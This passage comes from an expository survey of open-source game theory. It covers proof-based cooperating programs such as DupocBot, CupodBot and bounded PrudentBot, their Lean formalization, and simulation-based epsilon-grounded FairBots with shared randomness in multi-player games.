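The theorem's proof avoids the endless chain by using a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ has a short proof, the two programs cooperate." Suppose Ψ has a short proof. The system can verify that proof and combine it with Ψ to get a proof of cooperation that still fits the budget. The programs find this proof and cooperate. So a short proof of Ψ would lead to cooperation, which is what Ψ states, and this reasoning is itself a short proof of Ψ. The programs therefore cooperate, and no one has to trace what one program proves about the other's proofs about the first.

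Critch's result also covers agents with different code and different budgets, provided that each one, roughly speaking, cooperates with any counterpart whose cooperation is easy enough to prove. Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic variant that looks for a proof that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When budgets are large and q is at least ½, two of these agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. At q = 0.9 that is 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

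### CupodBot, the friendlier program that does worse

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default. It cooperates unless it finds a proof within its budget that its counterpart defects. It never exploits its counterpart, since it defects only after proving that the counterpart defects too. Many readers of Critch and colleagues expected this more generous program to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

Two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. The five steps above still work with "defects" in place of "cooperates", just as they do for FairBot with its rule reversed. A short proof that CupodBot defects would make it defect, so such a proof exists. With a small budget, such as k = 10, CupodBot can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and loses 1. With k equal to a billion, or about 200,000 pages of text, it certainly finds the proof.

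Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each may come to expect the other to defect, and defect in response. Critch and colleagues advise organisations to change their internal policy before becoming transparent, from "cooperate unless we know they won't" to "cooperate once we know they will". Two organisations with the latter policy could sign a statement predicting their own cooperation, and the statement would come true without a contract to enforce it. The comparison with programs is suggestive but imperfect, because an organisation's staff, unlike a submitted program, can change their minds after the inspection.

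### Programs that reason about "if I cooperate"

DupocBot looks for a proof that its counterpart cooperates. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") looks for a proof of a weaker statement, that if CIMCIC cooperates, its counterpart does too. CIMCIC is still unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved this statement, and once it cooperates, the statement implies that its counterpart must cooperate too.

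Critch and colleagues prove that two CIMCICs with large budgets cooperate, even though each will cooperate only if the other does. They prove the same for CIMCIC and DupocBot. Let p[k] be "both CIMCICs cooperate". Adding a few lines to a proof of p[k] gives a proof of "if I cooperate, you cooperate", which is what each CIMCIC searches for. So if p[k] has a proof that uses up to half the budget, each CIMCIC finds the proof it needs, and the bounded theorem applies with f(k) = k/2.

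When the budgets are unlimited, CIMCIC and FairBot don't need Löb's theorem to cooperate, as *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb* points out. CIMCIC cooperates only after finding a proof, so whenever it cooperates, its cooperation is provable. FairBot would find that proof and cooperate too. This argument proves "if CIMCIC cooperates, FairBot cooperates", which is the statement CIMCIC must prove before it cooperates. The argument depends on knowing that CIMCIC never cooperates for a reason that FairBot can't follow.

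DIMCID is meant to preempt exploitation. It defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the counterpart's defection, and it cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues gave its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answered that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong, because with a large enough proof-search budget DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot.

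In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whenever I don't cooperate or you defect. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore almost a proof of the statement DIMCID is looking for. If such a proof existed, DIMCID would find the proof it searches for and defect. "DIMCID defects" is therefore self-fulfilling, and by the bounded theorem it is true. This argument doesn't depend on the counterpart's behaviour. "CIMCIC defects" is not self-fulfilling, because a proof that CIMCIC defects would make it cooperate.

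DIMCID thus always defects, as DefectBot does, but with a more complicated program. The result also shows that DIMCID and DupocBot defect against each other, which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. Three specialists got an "easy" example wrong, which is a good reason to distrust intuition about these programs and to have a computer check the proofs.

### What happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot

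Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when they meet with equal, large budgets, but they could not prove it. The conjecture would follow if the two bots had to take opposite actions, because DupocBot can't cooperate while its opponent defects. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged, but that symmetry doesn't guarantee opposite actions, because exchanging the actions in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof system. If the system writes cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, for example, a statement about one action might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about the other.

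Duclaux and colleagues get round this by choosing a system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of these equals 0 and the other equals 1. The axiom leaves open which is which. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any proof in this system and exchange the two symbols throughout. The result is still a proof. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't mention the symbols, the rules of logic don't depend on them, and the system includes the new axiom in both orders. The length stays the same too. So a statement has a proof within the budget exactly when the exchanged statement does.
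2. Exchange the actions in DupocBot's code, including the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot.
3. When the two meet, DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Exchanging the actions turns one of these statements into the other. By step 1, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot is unexploitable, so this can't happen.
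5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects by default and earns 3, and CupodBot cooperates by default and loses 1.

Step 3 has a technical problem that is easy to miss. A statement in arithmetic normally refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging two symbols in the statement would not change that number. Duclaux and colleagues instead build each program's name out of the action symbols, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

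The result holds at every budget, including small ones, as long as both programs have the same budget. It applies to this particular proof system, whereas the original question did not specify one.

### The proofs in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues formalized all of this in Lean, the proof-checking language that Berns had used for the modal agents with unlimited searches. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the human authors designed the definitions and the statements to prove. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the AI agents' work, though they do have to agree that ten basic definitions, such as those of a program and of a proof's length, mean what they should.

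About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the proof's length. The Lean version proves only that it grows no faster than the sixteenth power of the length. This weaker bound is enough, because the argument for the bounded theorem only involves verifying proofs that are tiny compared with the budget.

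The formalization covers all 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program with a copy of itself. It determines the outcome of 69 of them. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed.

### Why proving that a search fails can cost more than the search

In its match with CupodBot, DupocBot tries to prove that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot does cooperate, but no proof of this fits the budget. CupodBot cooperates only because its own proof search fails. The proof a search finds is enough to show that it succeeds, but showing that a search fails requires ruling out every text of up to k characters. Checking them one at a time would work, but writing out that check takes vastly more than k characters.

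When a program's search for a proof fails, proving what the program does next can require a longer proof than the search allowed. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The search can't succeed, since AntiBot would then cooperate and the system would have proved something false. So AntiBot defects. If every failed search with limit k had a proof of at most k characters establishing what the program did as a result, there would be such a proof that AntiBot defects. AntiBot's search would then have found it, which contradicts the fact that the search fails.

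For many searches, the length of the proof needed to show that the search fails depends on a question about consistency. Suppose an agent searches for a proof of up to k characters that DefectBot cooperates. The system can easily prove that DefectBot defects, so any proof that it cooperates could be extended slightly into a proof of a contradiction. To show that the search fails, it is therefore enough to show that no contradiction has a proof of up to about k characters. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that no contradiction has a proof of any length, but it can prove this for proofs up to any fixed length, if only by checking every text up to that length. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that proving this for proofs of up to n characters takes at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε above 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n characters would be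 enough.

This problem affects even very simple programs. CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof that its counterpart's code is exactly CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot has to prove this within k characters by showing that CupodTrollBot's search, also limited to k characters, fails. If the proof fits, both earn 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and earns 3, and CupodTrollBot loses 1 because its cooperation was too hard to prove.

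### Bounded PrudentBot

PrudentBot also requires a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues define one in which each of the two searches has the same budget k.

To cooperate with a copy of itself, PrudentBot has to prove that the copy would defect against DefectBot. The copy would defect because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates would fail. PrudentBot therefore needs a proof of at most k characters that a search with budget k fails. If one exists, the two programs cooperate and earn 2 each; otherwise both defect and earn 0. Whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with CIMCIC depends on the same condition. Against CooperateBot it earns 3 either way.

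This is in tension with the 2014 claim by Barasz and colleagues that readers could build bounded versions of all their agents, and that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold". One of those theorems is that PrudentBot cooperates with itself. Critch and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2022 that they didn't know whether existing logic was adequate for bounded versions of all the modal agents. The 2014 claim remains unproved for PrudentBot with equal budgets.

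But the budgets don't have to be equal. The original PrudentBot used a stronger proof system, PA+1, for its check on DefectBot. As Duclaux and colleagues remark, the bounded equivalent of a stronger system is a larger budget, although they don't work out that case. Let PrudentBot keep the budget k when it looks for a proof that its counterpart cooperates, and give it a much larger budget K for the DefectBot check. Then two PrudentBots do cooperate, for the following reasons:

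1. Either there is a proof of at most k characters that DefectBot cooperates, or there isn't.
2. If there isn't, going through every text of up to k characters proves as much. This also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The proof is enormous, but it fits if K is large enough.
3. If there is, the system contains a contradiction. A contradictory system proves everything, including that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and this proof fits into K characters too.
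4. Either way, the DefectBot check succeeds. The system can follow steps 1 to 3 for all k at once without knowing which case holds, so it never has to prove that it is consistent.
5. Once the DefectBot check is certain to succeed, PrudentBot's rule against its copy is the same as DupocBot's. The bounded theorem then shows that both cooperate when k is large.

PrudentBot's code must express K by a short formula, such as 2^(2^k), because proofs about the program must mention its code. If two people write their PrudentBots separately, each must make K large compared with the other's k. Under these conditions, the 2014 claim is correct for PrudentBot's cooperation with itself. It doesn't follow that every other modal agent has a bounded version that behaves like the original.

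### Could anyone run these programs?

The programs as published are far too slow to be practical. Critch and colleagues have them go through all possible texts in alphabetical order, using the 100 characters that Python counts as printable. There are 10^20 texts of ten characters. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years, and ten characters are too few to prove even that DefectBot defects. Giving one of the searches a budget of 2^(2^k) is therefore impractical.

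Oesterheld has cited this exponential search time as a reason to prefer simulation. Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If two DupocBots try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Existing proof software also uses rules of thumb to guide its search, rather than trying every string in alphabetical order. But a ready-made proof works only for the programs its author had in mind, so the more freely people can vary their programs, the more searching is left to do. Guiding the search also doesn't help when no proof exists, because the program must then reach its search limit or give up early.

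There is also no known figure for how large k has to be, because the theorems prove only that the programs cooperate above some threshold. Some of the proofs by Duclaux and colleagues rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that a proof exists but not how long it is. Their Lean code proves what the programs would do without running the searches. Someone who sets DupocBot's budget too low gets mutual defection where cooperation was possible, and has no formula for avoiding this. Critch and colleagues listed calculating usable budgets as an open problem. They also asked whether two DupocBots could cooperate when run on an ordinary computer, and guessed that they could.

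Large neural networks are harder to prove things about. The programs above are all a few lines long, and the proofs rely on facts that anyone can read in the code, such as "if DupocBot finds a proof, it cooperates", whereas a language model's weights contain no such lines. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot doesn't cooperate with counterparts made of "spaghetti code" that it can't analyse within its budget, even if they would have cooperated. Large networks are currently counterparts of this kind. Duclaux and colleagues name the gap between their toy programs and such networks as a main task for future work, and they expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute.

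A designer could avoid some of the difficulty by letting a short program make the final choice and using the network only for advice. The proof would then only have to cover the short program, much as Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that plays the game. This helps little if the network can act without going through that program.

Critch and colleagues suggest that formal proof may not be essential. Their argument needs a reasoner that can represent numbers and programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and refer to those derivations and the effort they take. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, so a learned system might reach cooperation through the same circular reasoning. But DupocBot is safe only because its proof system never proves anything false. If a learned system wrongly concluded that its counterpart would cooperate, it would cooperate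 alone and lose 1.

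## How can an agent cooperate by running its counterpart's program?

Two programs that run each other and copy the result never halt, and nothing in their code selects between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The ε-grounded FairBot, which Oesterheld published online in 2018 and in print in 2019, solves both problems with one extra line:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(X):
    with probability ε, return C
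    otherwise, return X(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

X is the counterpart's program, and ε is a small probability such as 0.05. Most of the time, the ε-grounded FairBot runs X with its own code as input and does whatever X does.

An agent that simulates its counterpart has to run the counterpart's program but doesn't have to analyze how it works. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives this as a reason to prefer simulation to proof when the counterpart is something like a large neural network.

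### Why the runs end, and end in cooperation

Suppose two ε-grounded FairBots, A and B, play each other. A will probably start by running B, the simulated B will probably run A, and so on. At every level there is a chance ε that the run returns C without simulating anything, which ends the chain. A chain of three runs looks like this:

1. The real A doesn't draw the ε case, so it runs B.
2. The simulated B doesn't draw it either, so it runs A.
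3. The simulated A draws the ε case and returns C.

The simulated B copies this C, and the real A copies it from B.

The chance that a chain needs more than n runs is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The program therefore halts with probability 1, although no fixed number of runs is always enough. A chain takes 1/ε runs on average, counting the real one. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about one chain in a hundred takes more than 90. The real B starts its own chain, so the whole match takes about 40 runs on average.

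However long the chain is, its last run returns C and every earlier run copies it, so both programs are certain to cooperate. The same result follows from a short equation. Let x be the probability that each program cooperates. It cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise it cooperates as often as its counterpart does:

> x = ε + (1 − ε)x

This simplifies to εx = ε, so x = 1 is the only solution. If ε were 0, the equation would be x = x, which every probability satisfies.

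An earlier program, Jessica Taylor's NicerBot, needs ε only for that second reason. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its counterpart. It gets that probability from a hypothetical oracle, which can answer even about programs that consult the oracle themselves, so there is no chain of simulations to end. Without ε, though, the oracle's answers would be consistent with two NicerBots cooperating with any probability.

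Howard's step-limited simulator also stops early, but only when its counterpart takes too long. It has to defect when that happens, because otherwise programs could exploit it by idling. The ε-grounded FairBot stops because of its own random draw, which a slow counterpart can't make more likely, so it can safely cooperate when it stops.

### What the counterpart can earn

Any program that halts against the ε-grounded FairBot has some probability p of cooperating with it. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. The counterpart gains 3 whenever the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and loses 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so on average it earns:

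> 3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε)

If ε is below 2/3, the counterpart's expected payoff rises with p, its probability of cooperating, so its best reply is to cooperate every time and earn 2. At ε = 0.05, DefectBot earns only 0.15 on average, and the ε-grounded FairBot loses 0.05. If ε is above 2/3, FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that the counterpart earns more by defecting.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) covers the case of two programs with different values of ε. The programs are in equilibrium, and both cooperate, if neither value is above 2/3 and at least one is above 0. So an ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate even with the naive program that always copies and never stops on its own, although the chain of simulations is then about twice as long.

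The limit of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. If cooperating still lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 but raised its counterpart's by only 1.1, ε would have to stay below about 0.09. A smaller gain from cooperation requires a smaller ε, which makes the programs run longer.

If the counterpart never halts, the ε-grounded FairBot usually doesn't halt either. Oesterheld therefore assumes either that every program halts or that failing to halt counts as a default action, such as defection.

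### The role of independent random numbers

These calculations assume that every run draws its own random numbers. Oesterheld models the draws as an infinite string of random bits that each program receives as an extra input. With ε = 1/32, the program cooperates without running a simulation if its first five bits are all 0. If each simulated run received the same string as the run that started it, two ε-grounded FairBots would see the same five bits at every level, so the chain of simulations would either stop at the first run or never stop.

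Because the draws are independent, a simulation shows how the counterpart tends to behave, but its actual move may differ. If the counterpart cooperates half the time, the ε-grounded FairBot may cooperate because the simulated counterpart did, while the real one defects. The ε-grounded FairBot can therefore be exploited, even apart from the ε chance that it cooperates without simulating. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, such mismatches don't change the average payoffs, which depend only on how often each player cooperates. In other games they can matter, and shared randomness can then help.

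The counterpart must also be as likely to cooperate in a simulation as in the real match. If it could tell the two apart, it could cooperate in simulations, defect in the real match, and earn a payoff of 3.

### Tit for tat inside a single game

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma many times against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

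In a chain of simulations, the innermost run acts as the first round. It has no earlier move to respond to, so it cooperates. The run that started it acts as the second round and responds to the first, and so on up to the last round, which is the only one that isn't simulated. In the three-run example above, A cooperates in round one, B copies A in round two, and A copies B in round three.

Suppose the players in a repeated game collect payoffs every round, and the game ends after each round with probability ε, so that it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. The ε-grounded FairBot's average payoff in its single game is then ε times the average total that tit for tat would collect in the repeated game. For example, if ε is 0.05, the repeated game lasts 20 rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round, for an average total of 40, so the corresponding FairBot payoff is 0.05 × 40 =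 2. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that, so FairBot's average payoff is 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05.

The random ending also affects the players' incentives, because a player who knew which round was last could defect in it without being punished. Cooper and colleagues explain that, in their version of these programs, a simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after it, so it can't determine whether it is a simulation.

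### Turning other strategies into programs

The same method works for other strategies and other two-player games. Oesterheld calls the general program the ε-grounded πBot, where π is a rule for reacting to the counterpart's last action:

```
ε-grounded πBot(X):
    with probability ε, return the opening move
    otherwise, run X(ε-grounded πBot) and call its action a
        return π(a)
```

In the ε-grounded FairBot, the opening move is C and π copies a. A designer could instead choose a more forgiving rule that sometimes cooperates after a defection or, in a game with many degrees of cooperation, one that always cooperates slightly more than the counterpart.

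Oesterheld proved that the program inherits properties of the strategy it comes from. If cooperation is the opponent's best reply to the strategy in the repeated game, it is also the best reply to the program in the single game. The program also inherits the strategy's exploitability, which Oesterheld measures in the interview with Filan by how much more the opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. An opponent that always defects against tit for tat finishes with 3 while tit for tat finishes with −1, a lead of 4. Against the ε-grounded FairBot at ε = 0.05, DefectBot's average lead is 0.05 × 4, or 0.2.

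Reliable cooperation depends on the opening move being cooperation, even though each run has only a small chance of making that move. Suppose a designer changes the opening move to defection to avoid the loss to DefectBot. The program now never cooperates with DefectBot, but two such programs always defect against each other, because every chain of simulations ends in a defection that all the other runs copy. If one of them meets an ordinary ε-grounded FairBot with the same small ε, each cooperates about half the time and earns about 1.

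Many repeated-game strategies don't fit this construction, because π takes only a single action as input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves four fixed rules: copy the action, do the opposite, always cooperate, or always defect. Filan mentions two strategies that need more information. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' last moves.

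A program could try to get both moves by running two simulations, one of the counterpart and one of itself. But each run would then start 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. At ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues work out how likely such a process is to end. A run halts if it stops at once, or if both of the simulations that it starts halt, so the probability h of halting satisfies:

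> h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below ½, the smaller is the true probability, which is about 5% at ε = 0.05. The same problem arises when a program must simulate two counterparts in a three-player game. Cooper and colleagues solve it by having each program control the random numbers that its simulations receive.

### Running time and the loss to defectors

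A designer who wants to lose less to defectors can lower ε, but the program then takes longer to cooperate with its own kind:

| ε | Average runs against a copy | Average loss to DefectBot | DefectBot's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

The loss is small compared with the gain from cooperation. At ε = 0.05, one match of mutual cooperation makes up for the losses to 40 DefectBots. Running time could be a bigger problem when each run is slow. If the counterpart's program needs to work for a minute before it simulates anything, a chain of 20 runs takes at least several minutes. Long chains arise only against counterparts that also simulate, since CooperateBot and DefectBot return a move immediately.

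Filan finds the long exchange wasteful, because a FairBot that uses proofs needs only one proof of its cooperation with itself and has no ε that lengthens it. Oesterheld agrees that two programs with a low ε spend a long time going back and forth "without getting anything out of it". He suggests that a compiler, which already simplifies code before it runs, could recognise that both programs will call each other until one of them stops, draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it wouldn't need the length, since copying C any number of times gives C.

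This compiler would check for a few specific patterns rather than search for proofs in general, so it would miss many programs that behave like the ε-grounded FairBot but look different. That is much less serious than CliqueBot's failure to recognise a variant of itself, because the programs would run the full simulation instead and still cooperate.

### Cooperation with CooperateBot

The ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so it earns 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how bad this is. Tit for tat also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, and people consider it a reasonable strategy.

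He thinks the right response depends on who wrote the counterpart. He would guess that around 30% of the entries in a tournament do nothing useful, so exploiting programs that cooperate unconditionally makes sense there. But someone who knows the research might choose a program at random from a ladder with CooperateBot at the bottom, like the one LaVictoire discussed. A program that exploited CooperateBot would lose the cooperation of the other programs on that ladder.

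It is also hard to exploit CooperateBot in a principled way, because the agent has to know whether its counterpart would cooperate even if the agent defected. In a repeated game, the agent could defect once and see what happens. In a one-shot game, it can't. It can't simply simulate the counterpart's response to a defection either, because the counterpart responds to the agent's code, and it is unclear what code a "version of me that defects" would have.

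Before copying its counterpart, the program could apply a cruder version of PrudentBot's test by running the counterpart against DefectBot and defecting if the counterpart cooperates. This doesn't make the runs multiply, because DefectBot never simulates anyone. But ε-grounded programs cooperate with DefectBot with probability ε, so a fair counterpart fails the test one time in 20. These errors add up over a chain of up to 20 or so runs, and two programs that use the test cooperate with each other only about 51% of the time. Running the test three times, and defecting only if the counterpart cooperates in all three, raises this to about 99.8%. The improved program earns 2.95 against CooperateBot instead of 2.

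Oesterheld considers checks for particular kinds of CooperateBot useful in a tournament but unsatisfying. One reason to doubt these checks is that the counterpart can read its opponent's code, so it can behave differently against DefectBot.

### What goes wrong without the random stop

A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes attempts to eliminate the chain of simulations. A program would test whether its counterpart is "nice", meaning that it won't try to exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. The program could then cooperate with every nice counterpart and defect against the rest.

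The simplest version runs the counterpart against CooperateBot, which ignores its input and always cooperates, and cooperates if the counterpart does. An ε-grounded FairBot passes this test after two short runs. But a hostile program can pass it too, by first running its opponent on an empty input. If the opponent still returns an action, the hostile program copies it. Otherwise it defects. It cooperates with CooperateBot and so passes the test, then defects in the real match and earns 3. This trick doesn't work against the ε-grounded FairBot, because it runs the counterpart on the same code that the counterpart reads in the real match.

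Another version inspects the counterpart's code. It replaces every instruction that runs an opponent with the answer C, then checks whether the edited program can still defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes again, since both of its lines now return C. A hostile program can also pass if it is written to cooperate only when its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The edit replaces the result of that test with C, so the edited program cooperates, but in the real match the inspector doesn't cooperate with DefectBot, so the hostile program defects. The inspector can prevent this by replacing only the instructions that run the inspector itself.

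Even then, two inspectors defect against each other. Neither runs its opponent, so the edit changes nothing, and each must still analyse a program that is analysing it.

A reader of the post suggested a fixed budget of computing steps instead, with each program passing part of its budget to the simulations it starts. This guarantees that the runs end. But a program that can read its budget can detect whether it is being simulated, because only the real run has the full amount. A counterpart could then cooperate when its budget is below the full amount and defect otherwise. The ε-grounded FairBot's random draws don't reveal this, because every run is equally likely to be the last.

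The random stop has its own weakness against counterparts with a short time limit. The post's BudgetBot runs its opponent for one second, copies the result if there is one, and defects if there isn't. Suppose one second is enough time for the ε-grounded FairBot to make ten draws. At ε = 0.05, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten ends the chain, and BudgetBot then defects. The same thing can happen in the ε-grounded FairBot's own simulation of BudgetBot, so it often defects as well. On average it earns about 0.8 and BudgetBot about 0.9, although both are programmed to reciprocate cooperation and would earn 2 each if they both cooperated. With ε = 0.5, BudgetBot would run out of time in fewer than one match in a thousand, but the ε-grounded FairBot would lose an average of 0.5 in each match against DefectBot.

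## Which outcomes can simulation reach, and when does it help?

In a three-player game, a program may need to simulate both of its counterparts. Each run would then start 2 − 2ε new runs on average, as with a program that simulates its counterpart and itself, so the simulations may never end if ε is below ½.

Simulating one other player is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose each of three players either cooperates, which gives everyone 1, or defects and keeps 2. Cooper and colleagues show that the players' programs can sustain cooperation if each picks one of the other two at random, simulates it, and copies its action, and if ε is at most 1/3. This works because defecting hurts both other players equally, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

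In another of their games, it matters who defected first. Players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or punish player 2 or 3 by moving 3 from that player to the other. If everyone cooperates and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. Player 2 could gain 5 by defecting, so player 1 has to be ready to punish. But if player 1's program simulates only player 2 and finds a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was responding to a defection by player 3 in a deeper simulation.

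### How shared randomness solves the problem

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read one endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then works as follows:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it works out what happened in T earlier, imaginary rounds. For each round, it runs every program, including itself, on the same list with some numbers removed from the front.
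4. It chooses its action in response to this whole history.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so the real match is round four:

| Round | List that the programs receive |
|---|---|
| 1 (simulated) | 0.02, … |
| 2 (simulated) | 0.88, 0.02, … |
| 3 (simulated) | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … |
| 4 (real) | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, … |

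Every simulation stops at the same number, 0.02, no matter how many simulations run. A program can't detect whether another program has removed numbers from the front of its list, so it can't determine whether it is in a simulation.

The number of runs still grows quickly because each simulation starts simulations of its own. With three players, a program in round 21 would need about a trillion runs (4^20). Nearly all of these are duplicates, so a program that stores and reuses each result needs only 60 simulations, one for each player in each of the 20 earlier rounds.

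Since the programs have the whole history, they can use strategies that the ε-grounded πBot can't, such as grim trigger. In the game with the punisher, players 2 and 3 can cooperate until someone defects and then defect themselves, while player 1 punishes whoever defected first. If player 2 always defects, it gets 11 when the real match is round one, which has probability ε, and 5 otherwise. At ε = 0.05 that averages 5.3, less than the 6 it gets by cooperating. Defecting gives a higher average only if ε is above 1/6.

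Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. With shared randomness and a small enough ε, the programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. These outcomes include all those in Tennenholtz's theorem except borderline cases where a player gets exactly that lowest payoff. They also include outcomes in which the players coordinate their random choices.

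The programs' text can differ, but they must use the same random numbers in the same way. Filan objects that the world has many public sources of random numbers and it isn't obvious which one to use or how. Oesterheld accepts this as a drawback of the method. He adds that programs with different values of ε still halt, because the simulations end no later than the first random number below all of those values. However, the match no longer corresponds exactly to a repeated game.

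The players could also create the shared numbers themselves. Each player writes a random string into its program, and the programs combine the strings. No player can bias the result if the others choose at random. But strings of limited length allow only a limited number of rounds, and a program that could identify the last possible round could rule out being in a simulation when it reached that round.

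A program may also have private random numbers, and simulations can't predict what the program will do with them. The programs in the theorem therefore punish any player whose program uses its private numbers. Filan doubts that programs would coordinate on this rule, and Oesterheld agrees that private randomness is harmless in some games.

### What simulation can't reach without shared randomness

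Without a shared list, each program can run its simulations on its own private list. The programs it simulates then agree with each other, but the real programs may not. One program's simulations may show everybody turning against a defector, while another's show everybody cooperating.

Such mismatches don't change the average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, or in any other game where each player's action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff, such as the game with the punisher. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness.

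In other games, a player can exploit the lack of coordination by deviating from the agreed action with probability q and arranging for each other player to detect this with probability at most q. Each player's detection is independent of the others' and of whether the deviation happens in the real match. Apart from borderline cases, programs of this kind can sustain an outcome only if the other players have punishments that make every such deviation unprofitable, whatever q is.

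A game between three pirates with 30 gold pieces shows what this rules out. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, and those who didn't defect get nothing. Only two can succeed at this, so if all three try, the third gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. A single lawyer can't stop a defector, and costs the pirate who hired it 1 gold piece if nobody defects.

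Two pirates can limit the third to 9 by hiring lawyers, so Tennenholtz's theorem covers the outcome of 10 each. Programs with shared randomness can sustain this outcome by cooperating until somebody deviates and then hiring lawyers. A defector gains 4 if its first defection happens in the real round and loses at least 1 if it happens earlier, so it has no expected gain from defecting when ε is at most 1/5.

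Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability ¾. The program bases its decision on the number just after the first number below ε in the list. Simulating an earlier round removes numbers only from the front of the list, so this number stays the same. In pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects either in every round or in none. The same is true of pirate 3's simulations, but they use a different list.

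If pirates 2 and 3 each hire a lawyer when they detect the defection, both do so with probability at most ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and pirate 1 then gets 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 14 if it really defects and 10 if it doesn't, which averages 13. Its overall average is 10.75, so pirate 1 gains by deviating. If the other two punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66, and mixing the two punishments doesn't deter it either.

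More elaborate simulations don't solve the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use their counterparts' code only by running it, and that can't punish anyone by refusing to halt. For given random numbers, each program has some depth, meaning the number of layers of simulation beneath it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches at least ¾ of the time. Suppose pirate 1 switches to a program that defects at depth d or more.
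2. A program is always deeper than the simulations it runs, so pirate 2's program can detect this only at depth d + 1 or more.
3. Punishing by defecting isn't enough, since pirate 1 would still average at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. Punishing with lawyers requires both of the other pirates. Even if pirate 3 always detects the deviation, pirate 2's program must reach depth d + 1 at least ¾ of the time.
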